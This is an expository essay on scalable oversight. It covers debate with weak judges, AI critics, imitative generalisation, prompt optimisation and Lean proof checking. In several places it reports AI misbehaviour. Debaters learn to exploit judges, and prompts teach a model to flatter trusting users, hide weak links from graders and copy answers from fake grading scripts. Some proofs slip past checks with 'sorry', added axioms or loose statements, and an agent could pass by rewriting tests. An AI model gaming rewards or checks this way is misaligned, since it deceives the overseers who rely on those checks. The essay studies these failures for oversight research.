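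A judge needs some skill to benefit from a debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested pairs of models on code and logic problems, with the stronger model debating and the weaker one judging. Debate helped in the three pairs whose judge was above a certain level of ability, such as Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as the judge. Some of the weaker judges failed to engage with the critic's reasoning. For debate to help, the debaters must also be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

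In separate experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges who saw only the two answers did at least as well as judges with either kind of help. Debate did worse mainly when both debaters were wrong. The judge then tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible, and a longer exchange gave it more such arguments. Human trials usually avoid this problem because the researchers ensure that one of the two answers is correct, but on a task that nobody can do yet, both debaters may well be wrong.

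Judges who already know a lot have less to gain from debate. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to models as well as people. Without debate, GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 85.3%. Debate raised GPT-5.2 to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4 to 78.9%, although the drop was just short of statistical significance. The human judges had started below 50%, so this comparison doesn't show that people judge debates better than models do.

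### When AI does the checking

People can judge only a small share of AI outputs, so AI will do much of the checking, as a critic, a reward model or a judge. AI systems vary a lot in how well they find flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, because different systems missed different errors.

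The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Ought's trial with film reviews showed the same weakness in human judges. Omissions are harder to catch because a critic has to know what a good paper would contain to notice that something is missing. Litvak did not count false alarms, so we don't know how much of a person's time the systems would waste.

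Critics also need testing on errors that fool people. Wen and colleagues (2024) noted that most research on AI assistance had not done this, apart from the work on AI critiques by Saunders and colleagues (2022). An assistant that helps people find obvious bugs might be of little use with a faulty program that passes every test they think to write.

AI judges are biased toward their own work. In Epoch AI's November study, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. This is a problem for any plan in which one copy of a model checks another, because the checker may favor the result for the same reasons the writer did. People's errors are less correlated with a model's than another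 model's errors are. In the October trial, the correlation was 0.41 between human judges and a model, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

Irving and colleagues proposed training models on the verdicts of debates, but few experiments have done so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats whether debate gives good rewards for training as a separate question from whether it helps a person find an answer, because a method that helps people may still give poor rewards. Carro and colleagues mention two results from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge, and the debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate gamed the reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback.

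### The price of a good judgement

In all of these trials, people had a fixed amount of time and help. Many of the judges would have done better with more time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the "correct" answers were those that three to five people had agreed on with no time limit. So people could settle the questions that judges got wrong 40% to 58% of the time in three minutes.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this is the usual case. Its example is an AI that takes a great many actions. People could understand any one of them given enough time, but they don't have enough time for all of them. AI help is then meant to produce better judgements with the same resources, or equally good judgements with fewer. People often discuss scalable oversight as if it were instead meant for judging actions that no human could ever understand.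 According to the essay, much of the danger is likely to come from early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. A developer that put all its resources into examining one harmful action by such a system would very probably see the harm, but it might miss the harm in the few minutes it can spare for each action.

On this view, whether people can evaluate a task depends on how much time is available for judging as well as on who the judges are. A thousand hours is enough for 20,000 judgements of three minutes each, or about 83 of twelve hours, the time that Wu and colleagues' raters needed to read a book. The quick judgements are better if their errors are random, but the 83 careful ones may be more useful if nearly everyone makes the same mistake in three minutes.

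The more a model learns from each human judgement, the fewer judgements its developer needs. The essay points out that if larger models need fewer examples, developers may do best to buy far fewer labels than they do now and spend much more on each. It calls for careful research on this trade-off and on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources put into it. Judgements also need to be fast, because an agent may have to wait while somebody reviews a risky action, and training works less well when labels arrive late.

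One reader of the essay asked what it would mean to understand a single action, since a left turn in a maze makes sense only as part of a route. Another reader answered with an example in which an AI submits a change to a program. To judge how good the change is and whether it is harmful, the reviewer looks at the relevant code, the tests and the purpose of the change, and can also check every step the AI took to make it.

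The trials only partly support this picture, because extra effort doesn't always improve judgement. Asking three people instead of one triples the effort, and in Xu and colleagues' trial it raised unaided accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9%. In the October trial, help that made people spend much longer on a question did not consistently make them more accurate. Recchia and colleagues' participants did extra research and became more confident in wrong answers. Extra time helps when the judge can use it to find decisive evidence, such as a sentence in a story or a test that a program fails. A judge who doesn't know what to look for may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

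## How would a reference manual written by AI widen the range?

With a good reference manual, a judge would know what to look for. In 2020, Christiano proposed a way to produce one, which he called learning the prior and which Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, calls imitative generalisation. AI searches for a manual that people find believable and that leads them to the right answers in cases with known answers. People then use the manual to judge new cases, and a model learns to imitate them. The hope is that people could then judge answers on the last step of the ladder of questions, where a model has learnt something useful that no explanation or quick experiment could confirm.

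### Knowledge that comes without an argument

The model described earlier prefers conservation of energy to adding up forces only because that has worked better on past problems. In a debate, an opponent could reply that forces have worked better, and neither side would have any further argument. As Barnes explained to Filan, the model could claim that its method did better on each half of those problems, and let its opponent challenge either claim. They could keep halving the set until the judge had only a few problems to check. But they would have to go back through the training data every time such a rule of thumb came up, which is impractical.

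An AI would need to go through the data only once to write the manual. Debaters could then settle which method to use by quoting the manual, just as they can settle a question about a story the judge can't see by quoting the story.

An ordinary neural network also learns rules of thumb from labelled examples, but nobody chooses which ones. Many rules fit the same examples equally well, and which of them the network learns depends on its prior, meaning the rules it favours before it sees any data. Christiano pointed out that this prior depends on details of the training method, such as which solutions the algorithm finds most easily, and is very different from the beliefs of a person who had studied the same data. The difference matters most in cases unlike the training examples.

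Barnes worries in particular about a network that reasons about its own training and works out what will score well. It would match even the labels that people got wrong, so it would score higher than a network that predicted the truth. Nobody knows what it would do on questions that people can't label. It might give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a more accurate one. Christiano proposes using people's sense of what is plausible, rather than the network's prior, to decide which rules carry over to new cases.

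### How the scheme works

Christiano developed the idea from forecasting. Suppose a planner wants forecasts on questions about the next few years and has a record of earlier questions and their outcomes. If the record is short and the questions are few, a person can study the record and write the forecasts without AI. If there are too many questions, people can answer a random sample, and a model can learn to imitate those people and answer the rest. The model then handles only questions of the same kind as its training examples, and the forecasts rely on human judgement about how the past applies to the future.

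When the record has billions of entries, nobody can study it, so the forecasters need a summary of its lessons. This summary might contain a few methods for extending trends, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The forecasters would take all of these as given.

Call the manual *Z*, a case *x* and its correct answer *y*. The scheme looks for the manual with the highest score:

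score(*Z*) = log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

Prior(*Z*) is how plausible people find the manual before they look at any data. P(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is the probability that a person gives to the correct answer in one case if they assume the manual is true. The Σ adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all the labelled cases. By Bayes's rule, the score is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability that a perfectly consistent person would give to the manual after studying all the data.

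People could never judge every manual on every case, so models stand in for them, as *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains:

1. People compare pairs of possible manuals and say which is more plausible. A model learns to predict Prior(*Z*) from their choices.
2. People look at a case together with a manual and judge how likely each answer would be if the manual were true. A second model learns to predict these judgements.
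3. An algorithm searches for the manual with the highest score, using the two models' predictions. As the search reaches new kinds of manual, people judge some of those too, and the models train again.
4. People use the winning manual to judge a random sample of the new cases.
5. A final model learns to imitate these judgements and deals with the remaining new cases.

Nobody has to think about more than one case at a time. The second model learns to predict what people would say, so memorising facts about the data doesn't help it. Those facts can improve the score only if they are in the manual, where people can read them. The manual may also give probabilities for uncertain claims. Barnes told Filan that *Z* should describe a range of possibilities, not a single best guess.

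The last step makes the final model reliable only on average. One reader of the proposal imagined a model that very rarely, and at random, gives a disastrous answer. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 for each case, the model has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 training cases without a disaster, and a 63% chance of causing at least one in the next 10,000 cases. Christiano agreed that developers would need some other protection against such rare failures, but said that without a manual, nobody would know which answers were good.

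### The husky on the grass

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them can't tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists. They have one set of photographs with the breeds marked and a second set without. Every husky in the first set is standing on snow, but some in the second set are on grass.

In Barnes's example, a manual could describe a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or it could contain the rule that any picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the marked photographs equally well, and a network trained in the usual way might learn either. People find the first far more plausible, so it gets the higher score, and with that manual they will recognise a husky on grass.

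This is easy enough that people might not need the scheme, since they could look through the marked photographs and make their own notes. The scheme becomes useful when the connection between appearance and breed is too complicated for people to work out from examples.

Two rules will rarely fit exactly equally well, so it is worth seeing what happens when they don't. Suppose people find the wolf rule 1,000 times more plausible than the white rule. On each marked photograph, someone who follows the wolf rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, perhaps because other breeds also look like wolves. Someone who follows the white rule gives it 0.99. Each photograph then favours the white rule by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and these factors multiply:

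| Marked photographs | How much better the white rule fits | Rule with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | Wolf, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 62 times | Wolf, by 16 to 1 |
| 167 | 980 times | Wolf, barely |
| 168 | 1,021 times | White, barely |
| 500 | 900 million times | White, by 900,000 to 1 |

The wolf rule starts with a lead of 6.91 in logarithms, and each photograph reduces that lead by 0.0412, so the 168th photograph eliminates it.

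People's sense of plausibility therefore gives the sensible rule a fixed head start, which any steady advantage in fit will eventually overcome. If people found the wolf rule a million times more plausible instead of a thousand times, it would still lose from the 335th photograph on. With a million photographs, a head start of 1,000 to 1 disappears if the white rule fits better by 0.0007% per photograph. The scheme is meant for data too large for people to study, where a fixed head start matters least.

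The calculation is sound. Someone who was sure that one of these two rules was right should also change their mind after enough photographs. But the score measures fit only on photographs where huskies and snow appear together, and the aim is to label photographs where they don't.

A better manual could solve this by describing the wolf-like dog and adding that whoever took these pictures mostly photographed huskies in winter. Labellers could then use both clues on the marked photographs, so this manual might fit them at least as well as the white rule does, and people would find it believable. Labellers would also know to ignore the second clue when a photograph shows a dog on grass. Whether the search keeps the sensible rule depends on whether it finds a manual that explains why the silly rule works so well.

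The same goes for the network that reasons about its own training. If whoever marked the photographs made systematic mistakes, a manual that explained how to predict the marker's choices would fit those choices better than one that explained how to recognise dogs. People could score it lower for being implausible, but again only by a fixed amount. A manual that described the breeds correctly and also listed the marker's usual mistakes might do just as well, and labellers could ignore that list when judging new photographs.

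### Text, a library or a network with notes

The simplest manual is a text that a person can read through. One difficulty is finding a good one, because training algorithms improve a network by making many tiny adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Barnes suggests having people write and revise possible descriptions, and training a model to do the same.

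Text may also be a poor way to convey the knowledge. People can probably learn a dog breed more easily from a few pictures than from a description, because much of how they recognise a dog is unconscious. Diagrams would help with dogs, since people are very good at seeing, but it is much less clear what would help them understand how proteins fold. Barnes told Filan that writing out everything AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has learnt would be hopelessly inefficient, and that nobody would understand the result.

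Christiano also considered a manual the size of a library, which nobody would read in full. Two AIs would debate what to predict in a given case, assuming that everything in the manual was true, and would quote the few passages that mattered. Because the full text might run to trillions of words, another model would produce passages only on request, expanding a simple outline one level at a time. Such a manual could hold far more knowledge, but the judge would then depend on a debate, in which a dishonest side may hide a flaw in a long argument. The judge would also depend on the model to keep its passages consistent with one another.

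In the third version, the manual is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. One note might say that one unit responds to dogs' ears, and another that the final unit indicates a husky. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together, so that people find the combination plausible and can use it to label photographs correctly.

Wrong notes would often lower the manual's score. If the notes described a unit as detecting pointed ears when it detected boats, people who relied on them would label dogs badly. A snow detector labelled "husky" is harder to catch, because it works just as well on the marked photographs. To catch it, people would have to rely on their sense of what is plausible. They could reject the "husky" unit because it responded to snow and ignored ears, tails and fur.

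This version can leave some parts unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs. A text manual would have to take them through each picture pixel by pixel. With an annotated network, they could read that it had detected a fluffy coat and no floppy ears, without knowing how. The search could also start from an ordinarily trained network, which would already contain many useful features.

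An annotated network would serve the same purpose as Olah's microscope AI, but people would not have to extract the knowledge from a finished network, because the search considers only things they can understand. Barnes gives the encouraging example of OpenAI Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what the parts of several image-recognition networks respond to. The team behind it learnt a lot about dog breeds by exploring it.

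A manual with a single instruction, to copy the output of a certain large network, is a problem for all three versions. It would fit the data very well, but people would be back to trusting a network they don't understand. To avoid this, they would have to consider that manual so implausible that any manual explaining some of the network's knowledge would beat it. Barnes thought this might be possible but found it very confusing to work out how. The husky calculation suggests why it would be hard, since with enough data a manual that explained more but fitted slightly worse would lose.

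### How long would it have to be?

Christiano was excited about the scheme, but he wrote from the start that he was nowhere near having a convincing argument that it was feasible. He first pictured a manual much bigger than a neural network, with another model compressing the manual. He later moved away from this, telling a reader that he expected the manual to be about the same size as the network, because a network's weights are already a condensed record of its training data and the manual only has to match them.

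He also wrote that this seemed really hard, and might just restate the original problem. To help people do as well as the network, the manual may have to closely resemble the network's weights. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years, and the reader would learn nothing from the numbers alone. Christiano set that difficulty aside for the time being and considered a person with enough time to study a manual that size. In her interview with Filan, Barnes said nobody had a version that seemed likely to work.

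Both thought the scheme worth continuing because it at least describes what success would look like. If it worked, people would have everything a network could have learnt from the data, in a form they could question. A partial manual could still be useful, since people often need only a few facts to spot a bad plan. But it would not let them predict as well as the network, so a developer who wanted the best predictions would be tempted to use the network instead.

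### How can anyone score a whole library?

A person may need only a few lines of a manual to use it on one case, but to judge the manual's plausibility they need a verdict on the whole thing. Irving's 2022 notes, *Learning the smooth prior*, explain that this is difficult because, although people can judge single statements fairly well, there is no simple way to combine those judgements.

Irving starts with the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, and rewords it three times, for example by changing "large" to "big". Suppose each version has a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is also about 90%, because they are nearly the same claim. If the manual also contains an unrelated statement with a 90% chance of being true, that tomatoes are usually red, the chance that everything in it is true falls to about 81%. Multiplying the five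 probabilities would give 59%.

If a longer manual repeated one claim in a thousand slightly different ways, multiplying the plausibilities would give about 10⁻⁴⁶ instead of 0.9. In the husky example, that error would cancel out the evidence of some 2,500 photographs.

Statements that mean the same could be grouped and each group counted once, but the groups don't always have clear boundaries. A language model can produce a long chain of sentences that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes. Each sentence nearly repeats the one before it, so there is no natural place to divide the chain, even though its first and last sentences are unrelated.

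Irving hoped that people could estimate how plausible all the statements are together by judging small groups of them. This can't always work. For example, "Anna is at the party", "Ben is at the party" and "exactly one of them is at the party" can't all be true, but any two of them can, so someone who checked only pairs would miss the contradiction. Checking larger groups doesn't remove the problem, because similar contradictions exist for any number of statements.

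Shah suggested using debate to address the problem. One AI states how plausible the manual is and splits it into halves. The other says which half it disagrees about, and they repeat this until they reach a single sentence. The judge then has to decide how likely that sentence is given everything else in the manual. Irving didn't know what a debate about that question would look like or whether a person could judge it.

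Shah also worried that more capable AI would find and exploit any errors that a simplified scoring method allowed. Irving thought these errors might stay within limits however capable the AI was, in which case people could allow for them with a safety margin. Doing so would require knowing how the simplification fails, which nobody had worked out. In the husky example, a moderate error, such as misjudging the plausibility of one rule by a factor of ten, moves the point at which the white rule wins by about 56 photographs.

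If people could score a whole manual, they could mark it down for contradictions that don't show up in a single debate. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An AI might recommend stimulus in one conversation and a higher minimum wage in another, and win a debate about each. A manual that supported both recommendations would contradict itself, so it should get a low score. Hubinger proposes getting some of this benefit without a manual by letting a debater point out what its opponent would have said on a different question.

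### Rules in plain language

Some experiments have tested parts of the scheme, mostly for other reasons. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a similar method on a small scale. A language model proposes rules in plain English, and a calculation then weighs each rule by a prior estimated from human judgements and by how well the rule fits the examples.

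Suppose somebody picks three numbers up to 100 according to a secret rule, and they are 8, 16 and 64. The rule "even numbers" allows these but fits them poorly, because three even numbers chosen at random would rarely all be powers of two. "Powers of two except 32" fits slightly better than "powers of two", because it leaves fewer numbers to choose from, but it sounds contrived, so it has a lower prior probability.

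The program could predict people's judgements on problems with numbers and sets. This suggests that a search through plain-language rules can use a human sense of plausibility. But the program was copying conclusions that people reach without help, so the experiment does not show that people could learn anything from such a search.

Biddulph and Carroll came closer to a manual that records new learning. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), they improved a language model without changing its weights, by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. The model attempts many tasks, and a reward function scores the results. A second model reads the attempts and scores and proposes better instructions. This cycle repeats, keeping the prompts that score highest. Anything learned this way has to be written in the prompt, where people can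 read it.

The researchers deliberately gave each of three tasks a faulty reward, to see whether the prompts would reveal how the model was exploiting it:

| Task | What the faulty reward encouraged |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint at a wrong answer | Following the hint |
| Replies to users with incorrect or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who had trusted AI uncritically, and correcting sceptical ones |
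| Word chains, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, with a critique by the model of its own work | Hiding weak links from the AI grader |

Prompts that led to frequent cheating usually described the cheating method in plain English. For the second task, one prompt told the model to look through its memories of a user for signs of trust or suspicion, then confirm the beliefs of trusting users and debunk those of sceptics. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated about as often, but their written reasoning mentioned the cheating less consistently and very rarely mentioned sorting users by trust.

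Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the bad instructions. The model given the edited prompt cheated less and did better by the standard the researchers cared about, so the useful instructions had survived. In Christiano's scheme, people's sense of plausibility is supposed to achieve roughly the same thing, but it guides the search from the beginning. Biddulph and Carroll's editing came after the search, which had been free to find a prompt that depended on cheating.

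Some of the edited prompts still encouraged cheating. One told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led it to support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Another described the model as a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script, which made it more likely to copy the answer from a fake grading script if the question contained one. A human reader could easily overlook how these words affected the model. In Christiano's scheme, people would follow the manual themselves, so a phrase that meant nothing to them would not raise the manual's score. But if models replaced those people to save time, the problem could return.

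The prompts also left out anything the model already did without instruction, because a readable record of learning covers only what is learnt while the record is being kept. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the critique of its own work even before the procedure began, so the prompt did not need to mention it. The researchers had to change the task so that the cheating was something the model could learn.

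In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Some of what reinforcement learning teaches may be hard to put into words, as Barnes feared. But the search may also have been too weak, since it makes a few large changes where reinforcement learning makes many small ones. Showing the second model examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, so at least some of the missing strategies could be put into words. Biddulph and Carroll expect better search methods to close more of it. They didn't test whether people could use the prompts to do or judge the tasks better.

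### Teaching chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learnt chess by playing against itself, plays much better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in its network that people didn't have and teach them to some of the world's best players.

The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero selected with worse ones it had searched, and looked for patterns of activity in the network, which they called concepts, that were stronger along the selected lines. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by showing it example positions with AlphaZero's moves. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these were not specific enough to AlphaZero's games compared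 with games between human grandmasters.

Four grandmasters, including former and current world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
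|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Everyone improved, but even these players still missed more than half of the new puzzles. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

The grandmasters may have learnt something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, they might have started looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players at this level look for such moves anyway. They could check for this in the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learnt much more from examples of a concept than from other positions in AlphaZero's games. They ran no such comparison with people, and they describe the study, which had only four players, as a proof of concept.

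In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, so White could later gain an advantage by sacrificing the queen, which would otherwise lose the game.

The method finds examples of a concept but doesn't describe it, and the grandmasters received the puzzles with no explanation of what the positions had in common. Schut and colleagues offer their own descriptions but warn that these may not capture the full idea. The study therefore supports Barnes's suspicion that examples can teach things that are hard to put into words. The manual might take a fourth form, a set of examples. But this would be hard to score for plausibility, because a reader would have to guess the rule before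 judging it.

Teaching by example also failed in some cases. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a concept about gaining space on the board while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but afterwards rejected its move in a new puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The researchers suggest that the players had learnt the idea but fell back on familiar strategies.

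One grandmaster called a plan of AlphaZero's useful but "not natural". If people had scored such ideas for plausibility, they would have given low scores to many of the ones most worth learning. The head start in Christiano's scheme has a fixed size, so a strange but correct rule can still win with enough data. The white rule about huskies would win in the same way. In chess, players can tell the two kinds of rule apart by trying them in new positions and seeing who wins.

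## When can a proof checker, a test or an experiment take the place of human judgement?

People don't need to be good at judging chess moves to tell whether AlphaZero's strange ones work, because the rules determine who wins. Some other tasks have a substitute for human judgement too. A program can check a proof, tests can check software, and events can show whether a forecast was right. But a person still has to choose the check, and an AI trained on it learns to pass it, whether or not that achieves what the person wanted.

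### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians leave out steps of a proof that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that computers do the checking, and Lean is the most popular program for it among mathematicians.

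Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean's library, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. A proof could go like this:

1. Let *a* and *b* be even. By the definition, *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m* for some numbers *k* and *m*.
2. So *a* + *b* = (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*).
3. The order and grouping of a sum make no difference, so *a* + *b* = (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*).
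4. That is *k* + *m* added to itself, so *a* + *b* is even.

In the formal version, each step names the definition or earlier theorem it uses. Step 3 is split into several smaller steps, one for each swap or regrouping. For each step, the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, applies the named definition or theorem to the previous line and checks that the result is exactly the next line. If the author had written (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *k*) by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how they found it or how confident they sound.

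Later proofs can cite anything in Lean's mathematical library, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems. But translating a proof into this form used to be very slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November they could do it in 30 hours.

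Nobody is going to read 13 million lines. In principle, if the kernel accepts the proof, a person only needs to read the statement at the top and judge whether it expresses what they meant.

People also need to make sure that the kernel really accepted the proof. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", which makes Lean treat it as filled, or can add the desired conclusion as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs designed to deceive, and recommends a tool called comparator for them. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel again and checks that it proves that exact statement. The person still has to trust the kernel, which had a bug in 2026. Checking the proof with a second kernel written by someone else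 reduces this risk, because a bug in one is less likely to be in the other too.

In a discussion among Lean's users, Rute (2025) noted that AI systems had rarely exploited such loopholes so far but might do so more often. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* shows how easy they are to exploit, using seven tiny files that all build without an error message. One file is legitimate. The other six are tricks, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Automatic checks expose three of the tricks. The other three pass every check because their proofs are valid and the deception is in the definitions or the statement.

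### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 3 and 17. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, "proves" a version with one small change. This version requires that nothing is left over when the even number is subtracted from the sum of two primes, instead of requiring that the primes add up to the even number.

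In ordinary arithmetic, two primes add up to an even number exactly when their sum minus that number is 0. But Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that it stops at 0, because they don't include negative numbers. In Lean, 3 + 3 − 20 is therefore 0, so the primes 3 and 3 meet the subtraction condition for 20 and for every larger even number. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true, but that statement isn't the Goldbach conjecture. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis checked, only the number 6 equals 3 + 3.

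A mistake that makes the formal statement false is easier to catch. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a Lean version that allows zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but its kernel will never accept a proof of it. A finished proof therefore rules out mistakes that make the statement false, but not mistakes that make it too easy to prove.

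This matters for theorems that take thousands of lines just to state. The startup Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most exotic groups on the list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the kernel accepted the proof. If a faulty definition had dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a definition so loose that it covered every simple group would have made the theorem trivial, and the kernel would have accepted a proof of that too.

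How much a person must still judge varies enormously. One of OpenAI's results restricts where the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, can equal zero. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Formally stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines beyond what is already in the library.

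### 722 manuscripts in one day

OpenAI released that result about the zeta function on 6 October 2026, in a set of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An unreleased model produced them, using on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% came with some Lean code.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel is very good at catching a wrong sign, because the next step of the proof no longer follows from the one before it.

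Another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs by 10 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) call this normal for mathematics at the frontier in *On mass-produced math*. They also describe a result that could fail in the same way as the withdrawn ones. It concerns whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, and it depends on two other results in the release that nobody had confirmed at the time.

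Some manuscripts come with Lean code that doesn't settle whether their main theorem is correct. Xena counts 290 results with code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though Xena's author had no reason to expect problems.

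There is still some reason to make the comparison. *The Footprint Moved*, from the personal website Artificial Wasteland, applies Xena's questions to 26 of the site's own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

A true theorem may also come with a flawed written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not match the proof in OpenAI's paper. An AI that has to produce code the kernel accepts can change the argument as it writes the code. This does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a student who learns the method from the paper could learn a mistake, because the kernel checks only the formal proof.

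When Aaronson (2026) wrote about the October papers in *The Mathocalypse*, a day after they appeared, hardly anyone had learned anything from them, and he had seen no sign that a human had understood more than a few of the proofs. One proof, which has a Lean certificate, settles the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant.

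Mathematicians differ over how much this matters. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this an appeal to authority. He doesn't count himself as knowing that a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. For someone deciding whether to accept an AI's theorem, Lean is a better authority than most, because its kernel can't miss a wrong sign on page 140 the way a tired referee can. Understanding the proof is needed for other purposes. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could find many further uses for them, unless they are content to leave that work to AI too.

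The amount of formal mathematics to understand is growing quickly. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's models. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts its Lean code at 17.4 million lines. Some enthusiasts want AI to formalise all of mathematics as fast as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Quanta Magazine reports that an attempt by Meta in May to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. A wrong definition in a shared library would be worse than a wrong proof, because every later statement that used the definition would also mean something other than it seemed to.

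### Tests check what somebody thought of

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose a programmer tests a leap-year function on 2023, 2024 and 2028. A function that accepts every year divisible by four passes all three tests but wrongly accepts 2100. A function that only stores the answers for those three years also passes. An AI agent with access to the test file could pass by changing the tests.

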